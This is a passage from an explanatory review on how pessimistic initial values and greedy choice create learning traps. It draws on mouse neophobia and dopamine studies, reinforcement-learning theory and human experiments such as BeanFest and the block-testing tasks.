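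In 15 further mice, the researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum. It rose when the mouse was closest to the object, not when it set out. Mice with larger responses on the first day spent less time near the object and took longer to engage with it. Three never engaged. After the researchers controlled for the number of earlier visits, the size of the dopamine response was still related to the kind of visit that came next, but no longer to the kind of visit in progress. These correlations can't prove that dopamine causes the differences between mice, but a teaching signal would produce them, and the toxin experiment shows that the neurons affect engagement.

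### How a default prediction of harm can turn into avoidance

Akiti and colleagues explain these results with a learner that predicts threat instead of reward. In the first version they tried, the object is harmful. The predicted threat then rises from visit to visit and levels off, so the model can't explain the mice that eventually engaged with the object. In their preferred version, the object is harmless, but the learner starts with a prediction of threat above zero for the moment it reaches the object. They call this a shaping bonus, after Kakade and Dayan, although here it predicts harm. A high initial prediction of threat has the same effect as a low initial value.

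The mouse decides what to do shortly before it reaches the object, at a point where it initially predicts no threat. On each visit, bootstrapping moves the prediction at this decision point towards the prediction at the object, which is itself falling because nothing bad happens there. The prediction at the decision point therefore rises at first and later falls.

The table gives the predicted threat for a mouse that keeps visiting, in a simplified version with two points and a learning rate of 0.1. The first two columns of figures are for a default of 1, and the last is for a default of 0.5.

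| Visits so far | At the object, default 1 | At the decision point, default 1 | At the decision point, default 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Suppose the mouse avoids the object whenever the prediction at the decision point is above 0.2, the threshold that Akiti and colleagues used. With a default of 0.5, the prediction peaks just below the threshold, and the mouse keeps visiting until it has learned that the object is harmless. With a default of 1, the prediction crosses the threshold after the third visit. If the mouse then stays away, it is in a learning trap, because the prediction remains at 0.24 and only further visits, 22 of them, would have brought it back under 0.2. A moderate difference in the default produces opposite behaviour,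 which is how the model accounts for the differences between mice.

The full model also tracks how uncertain the prediction is, and this uncertainty starts high and shrinks with each visit. The learner engages only when it is confident that the threat is below the threshold, avoids the object when the threat is clearly above it, and otherwise makes cautious visits. A low default therefore leads to a brief inspection and then engagement, a somewhat higher one to a longer inspection, and a high one to inspection and then avoidance. In the model, a mouse that already knows the object has learned enough to remove the effect of the default, but some uncertainty remains because the object is in an unexpected place. It therefore inspects briefly and then engages, as the real mice did.

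The model reproduces the general course of the behaviour, but it is less well tested than the experimental findings. Akiti and colleagues chose fixed settings, varied the default, and did not fit the model to individual mice. Their simulated mouse also completes every visit, even if it would have decided not to, so the simulation doesn't produce permanent avoidance. The researchers infer permanent avoidance from the simulation by reasonably assuming that a mouse that stays away learns nothing more about the object.

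The model may also unlearn threats too easily, because it lowers predictions of threat that are too high at the same rate as it raises those that are too low. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida report that the neurons supplying the tail of the striatum did not become less active when an expected air puff failed to arrive. They suggest that the absence of a threat does little to weaken the prediction. If so, a high initial prediction of threat would last longer in a real mouse than in the simulated one, even if the real mouse kept visiting.

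Pessimism also spreads backwards less easily than optimism. Q-learning passes back only the highest estimate in the next state, so a low initial value for one action there doesn't deter the learner if another action has a higher estimate. A Q-learner near the object could always turn round, so its estimate for walking that far would stay as high as its estimate for turning round. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the default spreads back because the simulated mouse always continues to the object, so the prediction at each point is for a completed visit.

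### Why do the mice approach at all?

A greedy learner with a low enough initial value for the object would never go near it, yet every mouse did. The model avoids this problem by attaching the default to the object at close range, so the mouse has nothing to fear until it has been close to the object. Akiti and colleagues acknowledge that sights and smells could also trigger a default from further away. They also assume that another brain system makes the mouse want to approach, but they leave that system out of the model.

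The comparison with initial values therefore needs two estimates, one for reward and one for harm. A mouse could start out optimistic about what it might gain from a new object and pessimistic about what the object might do to it. If it combined these into a single value, it would have no reason to treat an object with high expected reward and high expected harm differently from one with neither, although a quick, cautious inspection makes sense only for the first. Mice plausibly keep the two estimates separate, since they have separate dopamine pathways for reward and threat.

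### Is the object frightening because it is new?

Akiti and colleagues propose that the brain bases its quick first guess at how dangerous a stimulus is on physical salience, or how strongly the stimulus stands out, rather than on newness. Earlier recordings had shown that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rises with the intensity of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a sound. Newness still matters because the animal hasn't yet had a chance to correct its guess. On this view, a very neophobic animal may be unusually sensitive to strong stimuli but recognise what is new as well as other animals do.

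This makes the default more like an informed guess than like the uniform initial values designers usually give artificial learners. A large or noisy new object should frighten a mouse more than a small, quiet one. Akiti and colleagues did not vary the object's salience to test this, but Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) did a related experiment in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, using a moving object they called a monster. Thirsty mice could leave a shelter to fetch water from an arena. If a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster, which never hurt the mice, charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter.

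All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, and most then fled without the water. Over the first day, they turned back before the line more and more often, and closer to the shelter. The predicted threat thus seemed to spread from the encounter to earlier moments, as it does under bootstrapping. A motionless monster caused little avoidance in mice that had never seen it move, although it was just as new to them. After they had seen it charge, it kept them from the water on most trials even when it stood still.

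Mice avoided a big monster more than a small one, and the big one produced a larger dopamine response in the tail of the striatum, though that comparison had only three mice in each group. Among 19 mice, those with larger dopamine responses to the monster avoided it more, with a correlation of 0.69.

These results favour salience over newness as the source of the threat. They are less conclusive about initial values, because a loud, charging object may be unpleasant in itself, and the mice could have learned to avoid it through ordinary experience, without any mistaken default value. Simple unlearning also does not easily explain what happened later. Over the following days the mice collected more and more of the water, but they still hurried back to the shelter much faster than when there was no monster. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the mice overcame the threat while still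 predicting it. A strong enough reward can therefore bring an animal back to something it still considers dangerous. One type of neuron in the tail of the striatum promoted avoidance, and another helped the mice to overcome it.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Akiti and colleagues also built a rival model with no prediction of harm, in which the tail of the striatum predicts how much the object will surprise the mouse. A moderate amount of expected surprise makes the mouse inspect the object, a large amount makes it stay away, and a very small amount lets it relax. The expected surprise near the object rises and then falls as the mouse learns about it. Both models produce inspection followed by either engagement or avoidance, so the course of the behaviour doesn't show which is right. Both also fit the finding that the treated mice used cautious movements less often, because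 removing the signal would reduce inspection in the rival model and a lower predicted threat would shorten it in the main one. The results with air puffs give some reason to prefer a prediction of threat, since mice without these neurons failed to avoid something unpleasant that was no longer new.

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, fitted a different kind of model to the same 26 mice, one mouse at a time. Their simulated mouse plans ahead, weighing its curiosity about the object against the chance that a predator will notice it there, which it believes grows the longer it stays. They classed 12 mice as brave, 5 as intermediate and 9 as timid. The timid mice never engaged. Strong prior beliefs about danger, risk aversion (giving extra weight to the worst outcomes), or a mixture of the two could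 explain their behaviour, and the data couldn't separate these explanations. Differences in belief were enough to fit all the mice, while differences in risk aversion alone were not, which is some support for a pessimistic starting point. But the timid mice kept returning for short, cautious visits at a lower rate, which Shen and Dayan explain by curiosity that builds up again while the mouse is elsewhere. Since every safe visit weakens the belief in danger, they predict that even the most timid mice would eventually engage, though it might take a very long time.

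The continued visits are evidence against the idea that the timid mice were completely trapped. In the simplified model above, a mouse that crosses the threshold stops visiting and learns nothing more. The real mice were still gathering some evidence, and the experiment may have ended before they had enough to change their beliefs. A longer experiment, or one that made timid mice spend time near the object, could test this. Both Akiti and colleagues and Shen and Dayan imply that enough harmless exposure would end the avoidance. If it ended in some mice while others remained generally averse to risk when they faced new dangers, that would help to distinguish mistaken beliefs from risk aversion.

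Starting beliefs about danger may reflect experience. Shen and Dayan cite studies in which fish from waters with many predators inspected a predator more often than fish from safer waters did, but from further away. This is only indirect evidence about neophobia, because a predator is dangerous whether or not it is new. But it suggests that animals with more fear don't necessarily approach less often.

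### How artificial learners differ from mice

Standard artificial learners have no built-in expectation that an unfamiliar place is dangerous. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared one such learner with eight mice in a hexagonal arena full of obstacles. Each thirsty mouse had to cross the arena to reach water while a robot hunted for it and blew a puff of air at it if the two got too close. The artificial learner did a simulated version of the task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for each puff. The robot was not always in the learner's view.

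The mice succeeded in 86% of runs and the trained learner in about 80%, but they went about it very differently.

| | Mice | Artificial learner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Share of routes that mainly followed walls | about 70% | 0% |
| Typical behaviour at the entrance when the robot was out of sight | Waited | Set off directly for the goal |
| Response to an air puff | Avoided the robot after one | Usually needed several before it changed its behaviour |

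The mice were more cautious, yet they saw far more of the arena. A pessimistic initial value would instead make a greedy learner explore less. The mice's caution affected how they moved as well as where they went. They kept to the walls and paused to look around, which let them gather information at lower risk. This behavior resembles the cautious first visits to a new object, and a single low estimate for each unvisited place would not produce it.

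The comparison gives little direct evidence about initial values. Han and colleagues examined the learner after training, when experience had replaced many of its first estimates. The mice had several sessions a day, so the arena didn't stay new to them for long. The penalty of 1 may also have been too small to represent how bad an air puff from a pursuing robot is for a mouse. If the mice were more averse to the puff than the penalty implied, they would have had good reason to be more careful than the learner, even with perfect knowledge of the arena.

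Han and colleagues made the learner behave more like a mouse without lowering the initial value of unvisited places. They first multiplied its remembered penalties by 200, which made it explore more and follow walls. It still didn't wait at the entrance as the mice did, so they also made it avoid actions whose value was uncertain. With both changes, the overlap between the places it visited and the places the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%.

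## Why can mistaken caution last indefinitely?

A greedy learner never visits an untried option whose initial value is below its estimate for an option it already knows, so that initial value never changes. If a greedy bird initially values the new feeder at 2 seeds and expects 4 from the old one, it keeps going to the old one, whether the new feeder holds 6 seeds or 600.

This learning trap is permanent only if the estimate for the known option stays above the initial value, as it must when the old feeder always gives exactly 4 seeds. Suppose the old feeder instead gives 8 seeds on half the visits and nothing on the others, and the bird's learning rate is 0.1. Seven empty visits in a row lower an estimate of 4 to 1.9, which is below the new feeder's initial value of 2, so the bird tries the new feeder. A run of empty visits long enough to cause this is bound to happen eventually. A bird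 whose estimate of 4 is the average of 100 visits is much less likely to switch, because it would take more than 100 empty visits in a row to bring that estimate below 2.

### A trap with two actions

Rashid and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. The left action always gives a reward of 0.1, the right action always gives 1, and both estimates start at 0. The learner breaks the tie at random, so half the time it goes left first. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the left action then rises to 0.01. That is more than the estimate of 0 for the right action, so the learner goes left again. The left estimate keeps climbing towards 0.1 while the right estimate stays at 0, so the learner never takes the right action.

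An initial value of 0.5 would have prevented this, though it is still pessimistic for the right action. The first move left would have lowered the left estimate below 0.5, so the learner would have gone right next.

A trapped learner loses 0.9 at every step, so its regret after T steps is 0.9T, which is 900 after 1,000 steps and 90,000 after 100,000. This is much faster growth than the guarantee for UCB-H allows. Rashid and colleagues use the example to show that Q-learning has no such guarantee if its initial values are low and it chooses actions greedily. Count-based rewards don't help, because the learner earns them only for going left. Optimism in bootstrapping doesn't help either. The learner has to apply optimism when it compares the two actions, as it does in OPIQ.

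### How long random choices take to break the trap

Random choices can correct a learner's mistaken caution. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 1, and an untried option would always give 3 but has an initial value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first four visits to the untried option raise its estimate to 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03, so after the fourth, the learner ranks it above the safe option. If the learner picks at random between the two options one time in ten, it tries the new one on 5% of its steps and needs about 80 steps for four visits. Over those 80 steps, it forgoes about 150 in reward.

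The wait is far longer when the untried option lies several moves away. Suppose the learner can reach it only by making five particular moves in a row, and can turn back to the safe option at each point. Each move looks worse than turning back, so the learner makes it only by chance, with a probability of 0.05. One attempt in 3.2 million succeeds. The learner needs four successes before even the last move looks better than turning back, which takes about 13 million attempts. It then learns to prefer the earlier moves sooner, because each requires fewer chance moves in a row.

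The table gives the average number of attempts before the first success, with two actions to choose from at every point.

| Unattractive moves in a row | Every choice random | 10% of choices random | 1% of choices random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 | 8 million |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 million | 320 billion |

A learner that always chose at random would complete the route in 32 attempts. The other two find it hard because their greedy choices keep leading them back. In the combination lock of Jin and colleagues, the estimates start out tied, so the odds are like those in the first column, though with more actions and more steps. A small reward nearby lowers the odds by breaking the ties in favor of the wrong actions. Lim and DeJong's pessimistic learners had this problem, as did an ordinary DQN that Rashid and colleagues ran on their 100-state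 chain. The DQN relied on random choices to explore and visited little of the chain.

The random choices also have to continue for long enough, but designers usually make them rarer as learning goes on. In the earlier case, where the untried option is one move away, a learner that chooses randomly with probability 1/t at step t makes an average of four visits in about 1,700 steps. If the probability is 1/t², the learner makes fewer than two random choices on average, however long it runs, so most such learners never visit the option four times.

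### Bad luck can do what a low initial value does

A learner can also come to avoid an option that it has tried. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which a learner tries each action once and chooses greedily from then on. With probability 1/4, the better action gives a poor reward on its only trial, and the learner never tries it again. Its regret then grows linearly, as in the two-action example, but its initial values are not the cause.

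The book traces this failure to partial feedback, meaning that the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. If it saw the reward of every action each time, greedy choice would work well. A low initial value can last for the same reason. A bird that could see into both feeders from its perch would correct its estimate for the new one without landing there.

The two causes are easy to confuse. In the textbook test with ten arms, the greedy learner missed the best arm in about two-thirds of the problems. The textbook attributes this to disappointing first samples of that arm, but some of the failures must have come from the initial value. Every estimate started at 0, so a learner whose first arm kept a positive average had no reason to try the others and could miss the best arm without ever sampling it.

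The cause matters because a higher initial value gets every option tried but doesn't protect an option from a bad first result. Rashid and colleagues show that even OPIQ's fading bonus can be too weak to provide that protection. Suppose the left action pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while the right action always pays 0.25. The learner uses OPIQ with C = 1 and M = 2, without its count-based rewards. If the first try on the left pays nothing, the left action's adjusted estimate drops to 0.25. The right action's adjusted estimate is 0.25 plus a bonus that shrinks but never reaches 0, so the learner chooses the right action forever. This happens to at least half of such learners.

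The two causes also differ in how many learners they affect. If a thousand birds share the same low initial value for a new feeder, all of them avoid it. Bad luck affects only some of the birds, and the others find out what the feeder is worth.

Gathering more data first protects less against mistaken caution than it seems to. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) analysed customers who arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews and pick one of two products. Each customer wants the best product for themselves and nobody experiments to help later customers, so together they behave like one greedy learner. Earlier arguments mostly covered the case where every initial sample of the better product fails, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of samples grows. The paper proved a much higher lower bound on the probability that all but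 a few customers choose the worse product.

They also considered customers who mark a product down because they are unsure of it. With any level of this pessimism, failure was about as likely as with plain averages. Optimism made failure less likely, and the probability fell exponentially as optimism grew, but no fixed amount of optimism brought it to zero.

### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists had studied the same process, which Denrell and March (2001) called the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. After a few bad outcomes, a learner keeps avoiding an option and so never takes the further samples that could have corrected its low estimate. Kim, Terlaak and Yu (2023), in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, trace the name to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold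 one.

Denrell and March showed that a learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against both risky and novel options. For example, suppose one feeder always gives 4 seeds and another gives 8 or nothing with equal probability, so both average 4. A greedy bird with a learning rate of 0.9 currently estimates that the variable feeder gives 6. One empty visit lowers that estimate to 0.6, and the bird never returns. The reliable feeder can't cause such a drop. Someone watching a flock of these birds gather at the reliable feeder would conclude that they dislike risk, although their learning rule includes no such dislike.

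With a learning rate of 0.1, the same bird would need four empty visits in a row before it left. In simulations of a standard learning model, *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* finds that the effect is strong when the learning rate is high, when the learner strongly favours the option with the highest estimate, or both. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but such a learner also takes longer to give up options that really are poor.

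A bad impression can distort beliefs even if the learner samples the option less rather than avoiding it entirely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example where payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. It estimates the payoff by averaging all its samples. These estimates average −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with one below zero.

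This is because later samples dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. If the first two samples average +1, the ten that follow bring the expected final average down to 0.17. If they average −1, a single extra sample brings it up only to −0.67. The bias disappears as samples accumulate, so a learner that keeps sampling a little will still correct itself, but slowly. This may have been true of the timid mice that Akiti and colleagues studied, since they kept making short visits to the object.

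Allowing for small samples doesn't entirely remove the problem. Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, which does this by combining its prior belief with the evidence according to the laws of probability. The final beliefs of many such learners are unbiased on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, most of the learners still end up with a belief below the average true value, and a minority with larger overestimates balance them out.

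### Animals that learn to avoid all people

*Predator or provider?* (Goumas, Boogert and colleagues, 2022) simulates this process in wild animals that meet people. Some people are dangerous, some give food and some do nothing. At each meeting the animal either flees or stays, and it learns only if it stays. Staying near a dangerous person makes it more likely to flee next time, and staying near anyone else makes it less likely. In the simplest version, the animals can't tell one person from another.

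The researchers exposed the animals to a population in which 80% of people were dangerous, then cut that share to 20% after 100 meetings. For animals with a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of fleeing fell to the level it would have had if they had never met the more dangerous population. For those with a learning rate of 0.9, it stayed close to 1.

The update rule explains the difference. At a rate of 0.9, an animal that starts with an even chance of fleeing flees 95% of the time after one dangerous meeting and 99.5% of the time after two, and each further dangerous meeting makes staying ten times less likely. A single harmless meeting would lower its probability of fleeing to about 10%, but it hardly ever gets that evidence because it almost always flees. At a rate of 0.1, the animals fled about 80% of the time under the dangerous population, so they still stayed often enough to notice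 the change.

Goumas and colleagues found that animals could get stuck in mistaken caution, which they call a perceptual trap, because fast learners put heavy weight on a bad encounter. A low initial value was not the cause, since the animals' starting probability of fleeing did not affect how they eventually behaved, as long as it was below 1. The researchers expect that some added randomness in the animals' choices would disrupt the trap.

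The model has not been fitted to real animals, and it leaves out the risk of death. If one meeting in five could be fatal, fleeing from everyone might be sensible.

### A false belief that fits everything the learner sees

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck permanently. Their learner knows in advance which combinations of rewards are possible, and after each outcome it adopts the one that best fits its data. It can get stuck if one of the possible combinations is a "decoy", which makes an inferior option look best while giving that option its correct value.

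Suppose an old feeder is worth 4 and a new one is worth 6, but a bird believes the old one is worth 4 and the new one only 2. The bird therefore visits only the old feeder. Each visit yields the 4 it expects, so it never corrects its mistake about the new one.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that if a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each option, there is some probability that it will choose the inferior option forever. If there is no decoy, greedy choice succeeds with any starting data, and its regret grows only logarithmically. There is no decoy when the value of one option reveals the value of the other. For instance, if the bird knew that the two feeders' averages always added up to 10 seeds, it could learn that the old one averaged 4 and infer that the new one averaged 6.

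Such helpful knowledge is unusual, and greedy choice can fail in almost every problem where rewards vary linearly or smoothly from one option to the next. It does better when circumstances vary enough over time and rewards depend on them linearly, because different options then look best at different times and the learner tries them all without intending to explore. The theorem shows only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero, and Slivkins and colleagues point out that this probability could be very small. The full result also assumes a finite number of possible reward combinations.

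A pessimistic initial value can give the learner a decoy from the start, without any bad luck.

### Why mistaken optimism usually ends

A learner that underestimates a state avoids it, so it doesn't collect the evidence that would correct the estimate. Overestimates usually get corrected because they lead the learner to visit the state. Denrell describes the hot stove effect as a process that corrects overestimates but not underestimates.

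Mistaken caution can therefore lose more reward than mistaken optimism. Suppose the safe option is again worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. A learner that starts a worthless option at 3 abandons it after 11 visits, having lost 11 in total. A learner that starts an option worth 3 at 0 never tries it and loses 2 at every step, so by the sixth step it has lost 12, more than the optimistic learner ever will. This comparison assumes that the learner survives each visit and can absorb the loss.

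It also assumes that the learner can observe its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The learner starts next to the small coin, with the same high initial value for everything. If it can observe its rewards, it takes the small coin, lowers that estimate, explores elsewhere and eventually learns to go for the large coin. In a second version, it still receives the value of a coin but can't observe it unless it has first pushed a button, which reduces its total reward. Taking the small coin without pushing the button gives the learner no evidence against its high estimate. Both coins still look equally good, and the small one is closer, so the learner takes it every time.

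A greedy learner won't push the button, because pushing carries a known penalty and the coins look just as valuable without it. The learner has to push the button to find out that the best behaviour is to collect the large coin without pushing. More frequent rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. If every empty cell carried a visible penalty that grew with its distance from the large coin, the learner would still take the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

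Parisi and colleagues tested optimistic Q-learning in four small grid tasks, with 100 runs for each condition. It did as well as any method when rewards were visible and moves had predictable results. When the researchers hid each non-zero reward at random half the time, the learner often settled on inferior behaviour. It filled in each missing reward with its own prediction, and these predictions started as random guesses. So, unlike in the corridor, its estimates did change, but often in the wrong direction. A method that chose where to explore using visit counts rather than value estimates learned the best behaviour in the vast majority of runs.

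Optimism about a reward that can never be observed never fades, so a learner that relies on it will seek that reward forever. The learner in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes the worst about any reward it has not managed to observe, while a separate part of the method makes sure it looks for the rewards it can observe. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the learner never sees which. After enough attempts, it rules out going left for good. If the chest is there, this is a mistake that further exploration could not correct.

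## Do people stay trapped by expectations they never test?

People sometimes keep a false low expectation because they never test it. The clearest evidence comes from a computer game about beans in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, by Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004). Before the game, some players read that one kind of bean was bad when it was good. Most of them avoided it, and they tended to still think it was bad at the end.

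That experiment directly tests the claim about initial values, because the players held the low estimate before they had any experience. In most other experiments, people become cautious because they generalise from one bad object to similar ones, or because a few early samples mislead them. Those experiments can show that a lack of evidence sustains caution, but not that an initial value started it.

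### Beans that players can judge only by eating them

In the game BeanFest, players see one bean at a time and choose whether to eat it. A good bean adds 10 units of energy and a bad one takes away 10. Energy also falls by 1 every turn, and a player who reaches 0 dies. Players who don't eat a bean learn nothing about it. The beans differ in shape and number of speckles, but neither feature alone predicts which ones are good, so players have to learn about each kind separately. They see 36 beans three times each. Afterwards they judge beans as good or bad, without feedback.

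In the first experiment, 88 students judged 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would give 50%. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The players made mistakes because the beans were hard to tell apart, not because anyone had misled them, and their later choices corrected only some of the mistakes. Players who wrongly thought a bean was good found out when they ate it and lost energy, but those who wrongly thought a bean was bad avoided it and kept believing it was bad.

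Another possible explanation is that people remember losses better than gains. Fazio and colleagues tested this with 208 students. Half of them were shown what each bean would have done even when they refused it, and they learned about good and bad beans equally well. The other half, who didn't see this for the beans they refused, again did worse on the good ones. If better memory for losses were the cause, both groups should have shown the gap.

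The gap narrowed when the payoffs encouraged students to accept more beans. Students accepted beans 73% of the time when good beans added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2, compared with 63% when good beans added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10. Among the 137 students in this experiment, those who accepted more beans tended to have a smaller gap, with a correlation of −0.61.

The gap does not depend on human feelings about loss either. Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, trained a small neural network on the same beans. When the network learned only from beans it "ate", it identified nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. When it got feedback on every bean, eaten or not, it made no mistakes.

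Unlike the network, human players also tended to judge beans they had never seen as bad, even after full feedback. In the experiment with 208 students, they called about 57% of the unseen beans bad, although these beans resembled good and bad ones equally often. Players apparently gave more weight to a bean's resemblance to a bad one than to its resemblance to a good one. Their estimate for an untried bean was therefore slightly pessimistic, but it came from experience with similar beans. They also made these judgements when nothing was at stake, so it is unclear whether the bias would have stopped them from eating.

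Players did not start the game too pessimistic to try things. In the first experiment, they ate more than 60% of the beans in the first round. Wittmann and colleagues also found no general pessimism about new pictures in their gambling game.

### False advice before the first bean

Fazio and colleagues gave each of 75 students a note to plant an expectation. The note, supposedly from an earlier player who had done very well, said either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. A second note, from a player who had supposedly followed the advice, said that it had helped a lot. The advice was true for some students and false for others. The practice turns left out these beans, so nobody had experience of them. Students had 15 chances to eat one during the game.

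Players who had read false advice that the beans were good ate them, lost energy and changed their minds. By the fourth encounter, they avoided the beans as often as players who had received a correct warning. Players who had read false advice that the beans were bad did not reliably improve over the 15 encounters. At the end, this group judged the beans much less accurately than the other three groups, which all did very well. The interaction between the advice and the truth had a large effect, accounting for about 21% of the variation in accuracy that the other factors left unexplained.

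Greedy choice predicts this difference between high and low initial values. For beans that were good, the number of times a player ate them correlated at 0.89 with the player's final accuracy.

Avoidance explains only part of the effect. The advice still predicted players' final judgements after the researchers allowed for how often each player had eaten the beans, so some players seem to have trusted the note whatever they experienced. The strength of the advice also mattered. In an earlier version with milder advice and no second note, there was no overall effect, and the asymmetry appeared only among the roughly half of players who followed the advice the first two times they saw a relevant bean.

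A warning from a successful player is also better evidence than an arbitrary default such as zero, so it was reasonable to give it some weight. But a player who tasted a bad bean lost only 10 units of energy, and good beans could add 10 units at each of 15 encounters. If one taste was enough to tell whether the beans were good, trying them was worthwhile for anyone who saw more than a 1 in 16 chance that the advice was wrong. (This ignores a cap of 100 on a player's energy, which made the gains somewhat smaller.) The experiment is therefore good evidence that a credible low expectation can persist through 15 low-risk chances to test it, but it can't show whether the expectation would persist through hundreds.

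### One bad outcome, applied too widely

People can also trap themselves without false advice. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied learning traps that arise when people pay attention to only some features of what they are learning about.

Discussion slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe the task in terms of packages. Opening a blue, square package loses 1 point, opening any other package earns 1, and leaving a package earns nothing. Suppose packages are blue or red and square or round. Someone opens a blue square and loses a point, then opens a red circle and gains one. Both outcomes fit the rule "avoid blue", so this person stops opening blue packages. The rule is wrong about blue circles, but the person never opens one. Every red package earns a point as expected, so the person sees no sign of the mistake.

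If the four types are equally common, the simple rule earns 2 points for every four packages and the correct rule earns 3. In Rich and Gureckis's study, about a fifth of participants learned the correct rule when they saw outcomes only for what they chose, while most learned it when they saw every outcome. Several measures that the researchers expected to help did not keep people out of the trap.

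The finding has held up reasonably well. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two successes and one mixed result. In one of the successes, Ostrowski and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment and found an effect of similar size. *The role of attentional processes* reports that many people also fell into the trap in an eye-tracking experiment where a third feature was irrelevant.

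The false belief here is a decoy of the kind Slivkins and colleagues described, because it is correct about everything the learner still chooses, but it comes from generalisation. If people kept a separate estimate for each of the four types, a loss on a blue square would leave the estimate for blue circles at its initial value. People who judge by colour alone lower both estimates at once, much as the two-weight formula lowered the estimate for the bird's unvisited feeder. The experiment supports the claim that people don't correct low estimates for things they avoid, but it provides little evidence about the estimates they started with.

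### Children try things they expect to be bad

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a similar task to separate what people expect from what they are willing to try. Participants saw 16 wooden blocks, one at a time, and decided whether to put each on a machine. The blocks were striped or spotted, in black or white. Three of the four types earned participants a sticker (or a star, for adults), and the fourth lost them two. In a first study with 42 adults, only 10% learned the correct rule, while 69% had a rule based on colour or pattern alone.

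The most informative study compared 64 children with 45 adults. Participants chose whether to try each of the first four blocks, then guessed whether it was good before seeing any outcome.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried the first block | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| Tried the second block | 88% | 56% | 29% |
| Chance of trying a block they expected to be bad (model estimate) | 75.7% | 28.5% | 6.3% |
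| Share of good blocks tried over the whole game | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Average stickers or stars at the end | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

The guesses did not differ reliably between age groups, but the choices did. Adults almost never tried a block they expected to be bad, while the youngest children usually did. The youngest children's odds of learning the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule were about ten times the adults'. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 37.

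The children seem to have had similar value estimates to the adults but to have chosen less greedily. A pessimistic estimate traps a learner only if the learner acts on it, and the youngest children often didn't.

The first two rows of the table are the most relevant to initial values. Almost all the adults tried the first block, so they did not start out too pessimistic to experiment. That block was always good, and the second differed from it in both colour and pattern. Yet 71% of adults did not try the second block, although they had not yet had a bad outcome. They knew that some blocks were bad, and most guessed that this was one of them. This closely resembles avoidance caused by a pessimistic initial value, but the guess was correct, because the second block was always bad.

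Liquin and Gopnik then took away the choice of which blocks to test. They had 64 children (aged 4 and 5) and 70 adults test either all four types of block or only three, twice each. The results from the three types fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one.

| Share who gave the correct rule | Tested all four types | Tested only three types |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–5 | 59% | 16% |
| Adults | 43% | 6% |

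When children and adults had the same evidence, they did not differ reliably, so the evidence people collect explains much of the age difference. But more than half of the adults missed the correct rule even after testing every type twice. Some of them must have had trouble noticing or remembering the pattern, which would cause errors however much they explored.

The comparison between ages has some weaknesses. The children could look back at the blocks they had tried, while the adults had to remember them. The children also played in person for stickers, and the adults played online for 2 cents a star. The extra exploration did not bring more rewards within 16 turns, and the youngest children finished with the fewest. Each type appeared only four times, so trying an unknown type was worthwhile only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of being good. An adult who thought the chance was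 lower had good reason to avoid it.

### Good surroundings can preserve a false impression

Whether people correct a low estimate also depends on how often their favourite option wins. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2020 experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between two identical options after early samples had led them to believe that one was better. In a reward-rich setting, where both options won points 75% of the time and lost points otherwise, people stuck with their favourite and kept the false belief. In a reward-poor setting, where both options won only 25% of the time, they sampled more evenly and the belief disappeared.

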